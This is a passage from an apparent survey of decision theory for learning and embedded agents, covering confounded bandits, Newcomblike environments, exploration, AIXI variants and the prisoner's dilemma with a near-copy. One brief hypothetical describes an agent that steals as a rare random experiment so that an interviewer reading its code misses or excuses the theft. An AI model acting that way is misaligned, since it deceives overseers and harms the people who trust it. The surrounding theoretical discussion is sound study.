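| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15 per cent of the time on either machine. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30 per cent of the time, so inspectors run a trial that assigns people to machines at random. Each machine pays out exactly 30 per cent of the time in the trial, and the casino passes.

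Suppose a gambler records her own plays. All her data come from her own acts, but she still learns the wrong causal probability. She finds that machine 1 pays out 15 per cent of the time, although it would pay out 30 per cent of the time if she chose machines by flipping a coin. The rates differ because the drink and the lights affect both her choice and her winnings, and she records neither.

If she lets a coin decide, she will correctly estimate P(win | do(machine 1)) as 0.3, find that machine 2 is no better, and conclude that there is nothing more to learn. But her inclination contains useful information. If she feels drawn to machine 1, either she is sober and the lights are off, or she is drunk and they are blinking. Machine 1 then pays out with an average probability of (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15, and machine 2 with (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45. These probabilities are reversed if she feels drawn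 to machine 2. She should therefore always play the machine she is not drawn to, and she will win 45 per cent of the time.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call the general rule the regret decision criterion. An agent inclined towards x should choose the act a with the highest

E[Y_a | X = x]

which is the average reward that a would bring on occasions when the agent is inclined towards x. To estimate it, the agent stops just before acting, notes its inclination and then chooses at random. Watching gamblers play freely shows what following an inclination pays. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the algorithm has to learn what going against an inclination pays by trying it.

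In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard learning algorithm that ignored inclinations averaged about 150 fewer wins than a player who always knew the better machine, as we would expect from winning 30 per cent of the time instead of 45. An algorithm that took inclinations into account averaged about 11 fewer wins than that player, and one that also used data from watching gamblers averaged about one fewer.

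With a second set of payouts, watching gamblers and running a randomised trial both lead to the wrong policy. When gamblers choose freely, machine 1 pays out 40 per cent of the time and machine 2 only 15 per cent. In the trial, machine 2 does slightly better, paying out 37.5 per cent of the time compared with 35 per cent for machine 1. Going against one's inclination is better than following either result, and again wins 45 per cent of the time.

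The remedy is to add the inclination to the agent's input. The final act then depends only on the inclination and a random number, so the derivation applies again. As in the tickle defence, an agent that notices what is influencing it can remove the correlation between its act and the hidden state. Here the agent also has a reason to look for the influence, because knowing about it can help it win more.

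Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to sequences of decisions. They prove that the best policy that uses inclinations does at least as well as the best one that doesn't, since an agent can ignore its inclinations. If there are no hidden confounders, using inclinations doesn't improve on the best policy without them. For agents that change their minds several times before acting, they count only the last choice before the interruption as the inclination.

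This definition causes a problem when the agent learns. Once the gambler knows the trick, she may start to feel inclined towards the better machine. If she goes against that inclination too, she will play the machine the casino wants her to. The method therefore needs inclinations to come from a process that stays the same while the rest of the agent learns.

### When the environment responds to the policy

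A randomised trial can also mislead an agent when the environment responds to its policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, imagine a driverless car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. The trial would probably favour careful driving, because it prevents accidents and makes journeys only slightly longer. But if the company then makes all its cars drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys will take longer than in the trial, and careful driving will prevent fewer accidents. The trial correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a single day, which differs from the effect of the policy the company was choosing.

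Bell and colleagues study decision processes in which rewards and later states can depend on the policy as well as the act. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take one box but cannot foresee the result of any particular random choice. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The other box always contains 5. The expected rewards are therefore

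One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

The policy as a whole: p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one, whatever the policy. But the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10 a round, compared with 5 for always taking both.

A value-based learner estimates the reward that follows each act and comes to prefer the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues consider such a learner whose policy converges, whose estimates become accurate for that final policy, and which eventually almost always takes an act with the highest estimate. They prove that every act the final policy still takes must be the best available, given that policy. This condition is Jeffrey's ratifiability, applied to a policy instead of a decision. The only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem is always to take both boxes, so if such a learner converges,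 it ends up with a reward of 5.

Suppose the learner takes one box in 99 per cent of rounds and tries both in the rest. Taking one box pays 9.9 on average and taking both pays 14.9, so it switches. It now takes one box in only 1 per cent of rounds. Taking both now pays 5.1 on average and taking one pays 0.1, so it has no reason to switch back. Each time, it was right about the effect of the act under its current policy, but it did not take into account that changing the policy would empty the opaque box.

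A learner that averages over its whole history can make the opposite error. Suppose it spent half its rounds with p = 0.9 and half with p = 0.1. In the rounds when it took one box, its average reward was

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

because nine-tenths of those rounds came from the period when one box paid 9 on average. When it took both boxes, it averaged 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.8. The combined data favour one box, although both boxes paid 5 more in each period. The policy is a confounder here, since it influences both the act and the contents of the box.

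Some learners never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment varies continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. When the traveller tries to avoid Death in Aleppo or Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that picks the act with the higher estimate, except in rare random trials, can't do this. In a variant where the best policy was to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, learners that chose more randomly usually found this mixture if they reduced the randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three acts in which learners of this kind almost never settle.

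Environments can respond to a policy in more elaborate ways. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) considers environments that simulate the agent and base what happens next on what it would have done in other situations. The agent's record of its own acts would not include those situations.

The outcome is different if the predictor foresees the act itself. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary decision process, with rewards that depend only on the act, can represent the usual Newcomb problem, in which the predictor has a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about either choice, a learner that faces the problem repeatedly will find that taking one box earns 900,000 dollars on average and taking both earns 101,000, so it will settle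 on one box. It has learned a correlation, because something that shaped its act, such as its random number, also shaped the prediction without appearing in its input. The same learning algorithm can therefore learn to take both boxes or only one, depending on what the predictor knows.

An agent could instead compare whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that does this. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that cannot assign probabilities to all of their hypotheses. They compare policies by the lowest expected reward that the remaining hypotheses allow. In the Newcomb experiment, the opaque box could contain 10 and the transparent box always contained 1. The predictor had an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, and an agent that took one box with probability p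 faced a forecast of one-boxing with probability

q = p · (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The expected reward is 10q + (1 − p). It changes with p at a rate of 10 · (2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.55. The agent took one box above this accuracy and both boxes below it, which is the best policy in each case.

However, the agent did not learn this by acting. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they state that there was nothing to learn in this setting. Any planner with the same information that compared policies by expected reward would make the same choices. The experiment shows the advantage of evaluating policies instead of acts, but not how an agent could discover that its environment responds to its policy.

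Even when a learner is right about how its acts affect its rewards, the rewards may not reflect what its designers care about. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that an overseer rewards. Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took and sets the reward by estimating how much money the agent received. An overseer who conditions on the act will give a reward of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. The act causes this reward, so even a causal agent will take one box. If the overseer instead treats the act as an intervention and thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, the rewards are 500,000 and 501,000, and even an evidential agent will take both. The agent's own decision theory determines the choice only if the overseer sees the money.

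### Acts the agent never tries

The derivation also assumes that P(a|o) is above zero. An agent that always does the same thing can learn what follows that act but not what would follow another. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, describe an imaginary tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe that the sun would not rise without it. They correctly predict that the sun will rise after the ritual, but they have never seen a morning without it. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, because the agent's beliefs lead it to choose an act whose results never contradict those beliefs.

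An agent that can predict its own act has a similar problem before it has any data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. If the agent is certain that it will take the 10, the probabilities given that it takes the 5 are undefined, as they were for the program that foresaw its own choice in Newcomb's problem.

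Using logical proofs instead of probabilities can make things worse. Suppose the agent knows its own code and searches for a proof that taking the 5 leads to one amount and taking the 10 leads to a smaller amount. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Let C be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The agent can then reason as follows:

1. If C has a proof, the agent will find it, given enough time, and take the 5.
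2. The first half of C will then be true, because taking the 5 does yield 5.
3. The second half will also be true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true.
4. So if C has a proof, C is true.

By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove step 4 can also prove C. The agent therefore finds a proof of C and takes the 5. More time to think does not help. If the agent instead searches for any proof that settles what taking each bill leads to, starting with the shortest, it will take the 10 in this simple case. But misleading proofs can also be short, and the agent may find one first when its surroundings are harder to predict.

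A little uncertainty about the act is enough to define the conditional probabilities, but they can still be misleading. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always goes left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. For illustration, suppose going left is worth 5, going right 10 and damage −1,000. Suppose also that the agent goes right because of damage once in a million times, and with intact circuits once in a billion. Given that it goes right, the probability of damage is about 0.999, so going right has an expected value of about −989. The agent therefore keeps going left, even though choosing to go right would be better. The damage is a confounder, and the less often the agent goes right with intact circuits, the more strongly going right indicates damage.

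*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that, for any environment and any deterministic policy, an agent that treats its acts as evidence about the environment can have beliefs that make following that policy look best. Such an agent may take any departure from the policy as strong evidence that its environment gives low rewards.

Random exploration solves this problem in many cases. If the agent goes right at random in 1 per cent of cases, nearly all of its right turns will be unrelated to damage. The probability of damage given a right turn falls to about 0.0001, and the value of going right rises to about 9.9. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. *Embedded Agency* suggests that an agent too sure of what it will do should do something else.

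Exploration shows an agent what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action routinely. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may excuse it as an anomaly, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. If it then adopted stealing as a policy, the interviewer would not hire it. Random acts can also be dangerous, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* warns that they could leave an agent permanently unable to act.

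In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, exploration leads the learner away from the best policy. They prove that a learner that stops trying some of its acts need only meet a weaker condition when it settles, namely that all the acts it still takes have the same value. Any policy that always chooses the same act meets this condition. A learner that began by taking one box and never tried both could therefore keep earning 10 every round, without finding out that taking both boxes once would have paid 15.

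## Agents whose world model includes themselves

The learners in the last section were part of the environments they were learning about, because other drivers or a predictor could respond to their policies. Their models left this out. An agent could instead have a single model of both the world and itself. The theory of such agents grew out of AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI's own model covers only the world.

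### AIXI treats its acts as inputs

AIXI considers every program that takes a sequence of acts as input and returns a sequence of percepts, each made up of an observation and a reward. Shorter programs start with more weight. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, AIXI doesn't know which program describes its environment, so it chooses the acts with the highest expected total reward across all the programs. No computer could do this calculation exactly.

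As in Ortega and Braun's rule, only the percepts change the weights. Like Savage's agent, AIXI has formal independence because its model assigns no probabilities to acts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating her.

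In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues gave AIXI a model of itself. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. For each available act, it uses its self-model to predict what it would do afterwards, then picks the act with the highest expected reward. This choice improves slightly on the policy it had predicted. The self-model learns to expect such improvements, so looking one step ahead gradually substitutes for longer planning. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that the original proof of Self-AIXI's long-run optimality made unjustified assumptions, and repairs the proof by having the agent occasionally act at random.

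Self-AIXI assigns probabilities to its own acts, which Spohn would have forbidden, yet its acts give it no evidence about the environment. Its prior for a policy π and an environment ν is the product w(π) · w(ν), so acts change only the weights of policies and percepts change only the weights of environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, proves more generally that if an agent's prior makes its policy independent of its environment, the agent behaves just like one that never counts its acts as evidence, even if it predicts its own acts.

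### One prediction for acts and percepts

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an early account of AIXI, suggested another design, in which the agent also treats its own acts as random variables and conditions on them. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. Its hypotheses generate the whole history of acts and percepts, and a hypothesis gains weight whenever it predicts the agent's act better than the others do.

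Joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment. Suppose the agent presses 0 or 1 and the screen then shows the digit it pressed. AIXI learns this easily, because "the screen shows the digit" is one of its hypotheses and is right whatever the agent presses. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of presses, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes permanently confident that the next digit will match. This happens because joint AIXI's hypotheses have to predict the presses as well as the screen, and no program could generate these sequences.

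Joint AIXI's predictor assigns some probability to the sequence ending, because a program may stop producing output. We can partly remedy the failure by rescaling the predictions so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols sum to 1. The predictor can then learn any deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. Whether something similar holds for environments with chance is an open question. The failure also depends on the worst possible acts, which joint AIXI might never choose.

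Wyeth and Hutter also describe an agent that keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on percepts. One of its hypotheses is joint AIXI's own predictor, so it gives any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that either joint AIXI or AIXI gives it. An agent that never updates on its acts can therefore still learn to predict almost as well as one that does, because it can learn from its percepts that the evidential predictions are accurate.

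### Evidence from acts not yet taken

An agent that acts repeatedly can ask what its next act indicates, or what its whole plan indicates. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* therefore distinguishes two versions of EDT. Let h be the history so far, s the hidden state, a the next act and π the plan for later acts. The theories use these probabilities for the hidden state when they predict the next percept:

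Action-evidential: P(s|h, a)

Policy-evidential: P(s|h, a, π)

Causal: P(s|h)

CDT has only one version. An intervention on a later act reveals nothing about s, so adding the plan would make no difference.

The two versions of EDT give different answers in a problem about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The version here is simplified and uses invented numbers. Half of all people carry the parasite, which will cause an illness worth −10. The agent can pay a doctor 4 to remove any parasite. If it doesn't, it will have a stomach ache overnight with probability 0.9 as a carrier or 0.1 as a non-carrier. The next day it will meet a kitten. Stroking the kitten is worth 1, but 80 per cent of carriers stroke kittens, compared with 20 per cent of other people.

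An evidential agent that skips the doctor will leave the kitten alone. After a stomach ache, its probability of being a carrier is 0.69 if it abstains and 0.97 if it strokes the kitten, so stroking looks worse by 2.8 − 1 = 1.8. After a quiet night, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.31, with the same result. Seeing the doctor is worth −4 + 1 = −3, since a cured agent can stroke the kitten without learning anything bad. The theories value skipping the doctor as follows:

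Action-evidential: −10 × (0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.03) = −3.6

Policy-evidential: −10 × 0.2 = −2

Causal: −10 × 0.5 + 1 = −4

The action-evidential and causal agents therefore see the doctor. The policy-evidential agent does not, because it already counts its plan to ignore the kitten as evidence that it is healthy. The action-evidential agent can also foresee that it will ignore the kitten, but it does not count this as evidence of its health until it does so.

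In all three theories, the history h includes the agent's past acts, which count as evidence about s. Even the causal agent treats an act as an intervention only while evaluating it. If its model took P(a|s) from an expert who knew more than the agent, it would avoid self-delusion when choosing an act but fall into it one step later, once the act was part of h. Ortega and Braun's rule permanently leaves out the likelihood of the agent's acts.

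### Embedded Bayesian agents

Meulemans and colleagues build their agents on the action-evidential version. Each hypothesis λ is a "universe", which assigns probabilities to the agent's acts as well as to its percepts and may contain other agents. The agent repeats these steps:

1. It predicts the percepts that would follow each available act a, using the weights w(λ|h, a), and plans for the highest expected reward.
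2. It acts, and multiplies the weight of each universe by λ(a|h), the probability that the universe gave to the act.
3. It observes a percept e, and multiplies each weight by λ(e|h, a).
4. It rescales the weights and starts again.

The weights in the first step include the factor λ(a|h), so the agent considers what each act would indicate before choosing one. Every possible history must have positive probability, or some of these predictions would be undefined.

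The agent's predictions converge on the truth if its prior gives the true universe a positive weight w, a condition called the grain of truth. The agent's probability for any event is then at least w times the true probability, and its expected total prediction error, measured by relative entropy, is at most −ln w.

The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent. The agent's policy depends on its list of hypotheses, so adding the policy to that list may produce a new policy that isn't on it. A similar problem arises with other agents that model this one. One solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that use the oracle. If a program queries the oracle about its own action and then does the opposite, the oracle can answer at random, so that the program takes each action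 half the time.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such an oracle to construct a class of strategies that includes all computable strategies and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. The paper also applies it to Self-AIXI, giving that agent consistent beliefs about its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues extend the method to whole universes and offer an alternative to the oracle. Their ideal agents are still uncomputable, and every agent must use the same oracle, which coordinates their predictions in advance. A trained neural network would probably not satisfy the grain-of-truth condition.

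### The prisoner's dilemma with a near-copy

Suppose an agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy of itself. This table gives the agent's payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The copy makes the same move as the agent 90 per cent of the time, whichever move that is. Conditioning on the act gives

V(cooperate) = 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

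V(defect) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

so the evidential agent cooperates. It would do so as long as the probability of a match was above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An intervention leaves the probability p that the copy cooperates unchanged:

U(cooperate) = 3p

U(defect) = 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defecting is better by 1 + p for every p, so the causal agent defects.

The match need not come from any communication between the players. Suppose the agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, both players cooperate with probability 0.95, and in the other with probability 0.05. Within each universe the two moves are independent. But cooperating raises the weight of the first universe from 0.5 to 0.95, so the probability that the copy also cooperates is

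0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The agent's act is evidence about the copy's act only because the agent is unsure what kind of program they share. If it were certain that both players cooperate with probability 0.95, it would treat the copy's move as independent of its own. Even EDT would then recommend defecting, which has an expected payoff of 4.8, compared with 2.85 for cooperating. An agent that followed this recommendation would always defect, so its belief that it cooperates with probability 0.95 would be false.

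An agent may also have to learn that the other player resembles it. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents who play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Each agent starts with credence α that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise it assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let m be the prior probability that a policy would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defections, the odds that the other player is a copy are

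α · m : (1 − α) · m² = α : (1 − α) · m

and the agents cooperate once these odds are better than even. For example, let α be 0.1 and let m halve in each of the first few rounds. After four rounds the odds are 0.1 to 0.056, so the agents defect four times and cooperate from then on. But if policies that always defect have a prior probability of more than 1/9, m never falls far enough and the agents defect forever.

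The result therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues favour a high α, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones of similar complexity. They prove that a prior favouring short programs always links policies to environments to some extent. This supports considering the possibility that an opponent is similar, but it does not show that any particular opponent is.

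### Equilibria that rest on untested beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, which stay fixed when the player considers changing its own. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues show that Bayesian players in a known repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if they assume that the players' strategies are independent and if their hypotheses contain a grain of truth.

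Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium as one in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own model, including any correlation in that model between its acts and other agents' acts, and the model correctly predicts what actually happens. Embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate equilibrium of this kind in repeated games where everyone sees all the moves.

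Mutual cooperation between copies can satisfy both conditions. Suppose an agent gives probability 1 − ε to both players cooperating and ε to both defecting. However small ε is, the agent is certain that its copy will defect if the agent itself defects, so it cooperates. But once both players always cooperate, they never test this belief, just as the tribe in the last section never tested its belief about the sunrise. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter equilibrium, in which all the players evaluate departures from their policies using the same assumptions about how the players are related, but the right assumptions still have to be supplied externally.

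An agent that treats its acts as inputs can also cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues construct an agent whose hypotheses include an environment in which the other player's move copies its own. After enough matching moves, this agent cooperates because it believes that its move causes the other player's move. The belief is false, but the matching moves never contradict it. We therefore cannot tell from an agent's cooperation with its copy whether it uses its act as evidence or has a mistaken causal model.

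### Whether the correlation survives

Treating acts as evidence led to self-delusion in the prize-and-frog game, yet embedded agents treat their own acts as evidence at every step and can still predict accurately. The explanation depends on whether the correlation in the agent's model still holds when the agent itself generates the act.

When a model imitates an expert, the correlation between the choice and what the expert knew disappears, because the model samples its choice without that knowledge. Between near-copies, the correlation between their moves remains. If 1,000 such pairs play, about 900 will make matching moves, because the program that produces the agent's move also shapes the copy's. The agent therefore gets an accurate forecast of the copy's move by conditioning on its own.

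An embedded agent can learn which case it is in if its hypotheses include the truth about how it chooses. Suppose it starts the prize-and-frog game with credence 0.99 that its choices match the prize, as an expert's do, and 0.01 that they are unrelated to the prize. Before opening the first box, it expects to find the prize with probability 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. The expert never finds a frog, so the first frog rules out the expert hypothesis and lowers the agent's probability of finding the prize in the next game to 0.5. A model trained only on the expert's games may have no alternative hypothesis to switch to.

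Training on the agent's own games would have a similar effect: it would remove the false correlation with the prize, but near-copies' moves would still match in the training data. In the near-copy case, the three conditions for learning from one's own acts fail if the agent's model omits the features of its program that shape both moves.

### Whether it should guide the choice

A causal decision theorist can accept that the near-copies match 90 per cent of the time and still defect, just as Stalnaker's two-boxer would bet that the million is not in the box. So evidential and causal decision theorists can disagree about what to do even when they agree about what will follow each act.

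Meulemans and colleagues argue for EDT on the ground that do(a) represents an outside force changing the agent's behaviour. They accept CDT when the modelled system does not contain the agent. But an embedded agent's deliberation takes place within the universe, and no outside force breaks its connection to the copy's deliberation. An agent that ignores this connection discards evidence and usually gets a payoff of 1, whereas agents that use it usually get 3.

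Defenders of CDT can reply as they do in Newcomb's problem. The agent's act does not change the copy's move, and defecting earns 2 more if the copy cooperates and 1 more if it defects. Cooperators earn more on average only because they usually face cooperating copies. On this view, do(a) is meant to compare what the available acts would bring about, given whatever the copy is doing, and not to forecast what will happen.

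The argument from accurate prediction doesn't refute this reply, because both sides can make the same predictions. The argument from earnings is stronger, but it applies most clearly to someone designing both programs. That designer causes both moves, so even CDT would recommend programs that cooperate. Whether an agent should defect once it exists is still disputed.

Sequential problems reveal a weakness in both causal and evidential decision theory. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can pay 300,000 dollars for a contract that fines it 2,000 dollars for taking both boxes. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast after seeing whether the agent has signed, and is right 90 per cent of the time. A causal agent signs to prevent itself from taking both boxes, a choice it would later consider rational. It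 then takes one box and expects 900,000 − 300,000 = 600,000 dollars, instead of 101,000 without the contract. An evidential agent takes one box without buying the contract.

In another version, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Everitt, Leike and Hutter show that evidential agents avoid looking, because they would take both boxes once they knew the contents. If the box is equally likely to be full or empty before the agent acts, the action-evidential agent expects 501,000 dollars if it looks and 900,000 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to 399,000 dollars not to look. The policy-evidential agent counts its plan to take both boxes as evidence that the box is empty, so it expects only 101,000 dollars from looking and would pay up to 799,000 to avoid it. The causal agent takes both boxes either way, so it is indifferent to looking.

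Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, an agent chooses as though it were deciding the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself. But the agent has to consider what would be true if a fixed program gave a different output from the one it actually gives, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of this. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by making the agent uncertain which program it is, so that each act is compatible with some of its hypotheses. This makes the calculation well defined, but the agent still relies on evidence about a move it cannot influence, and defenders of CDT object to that.
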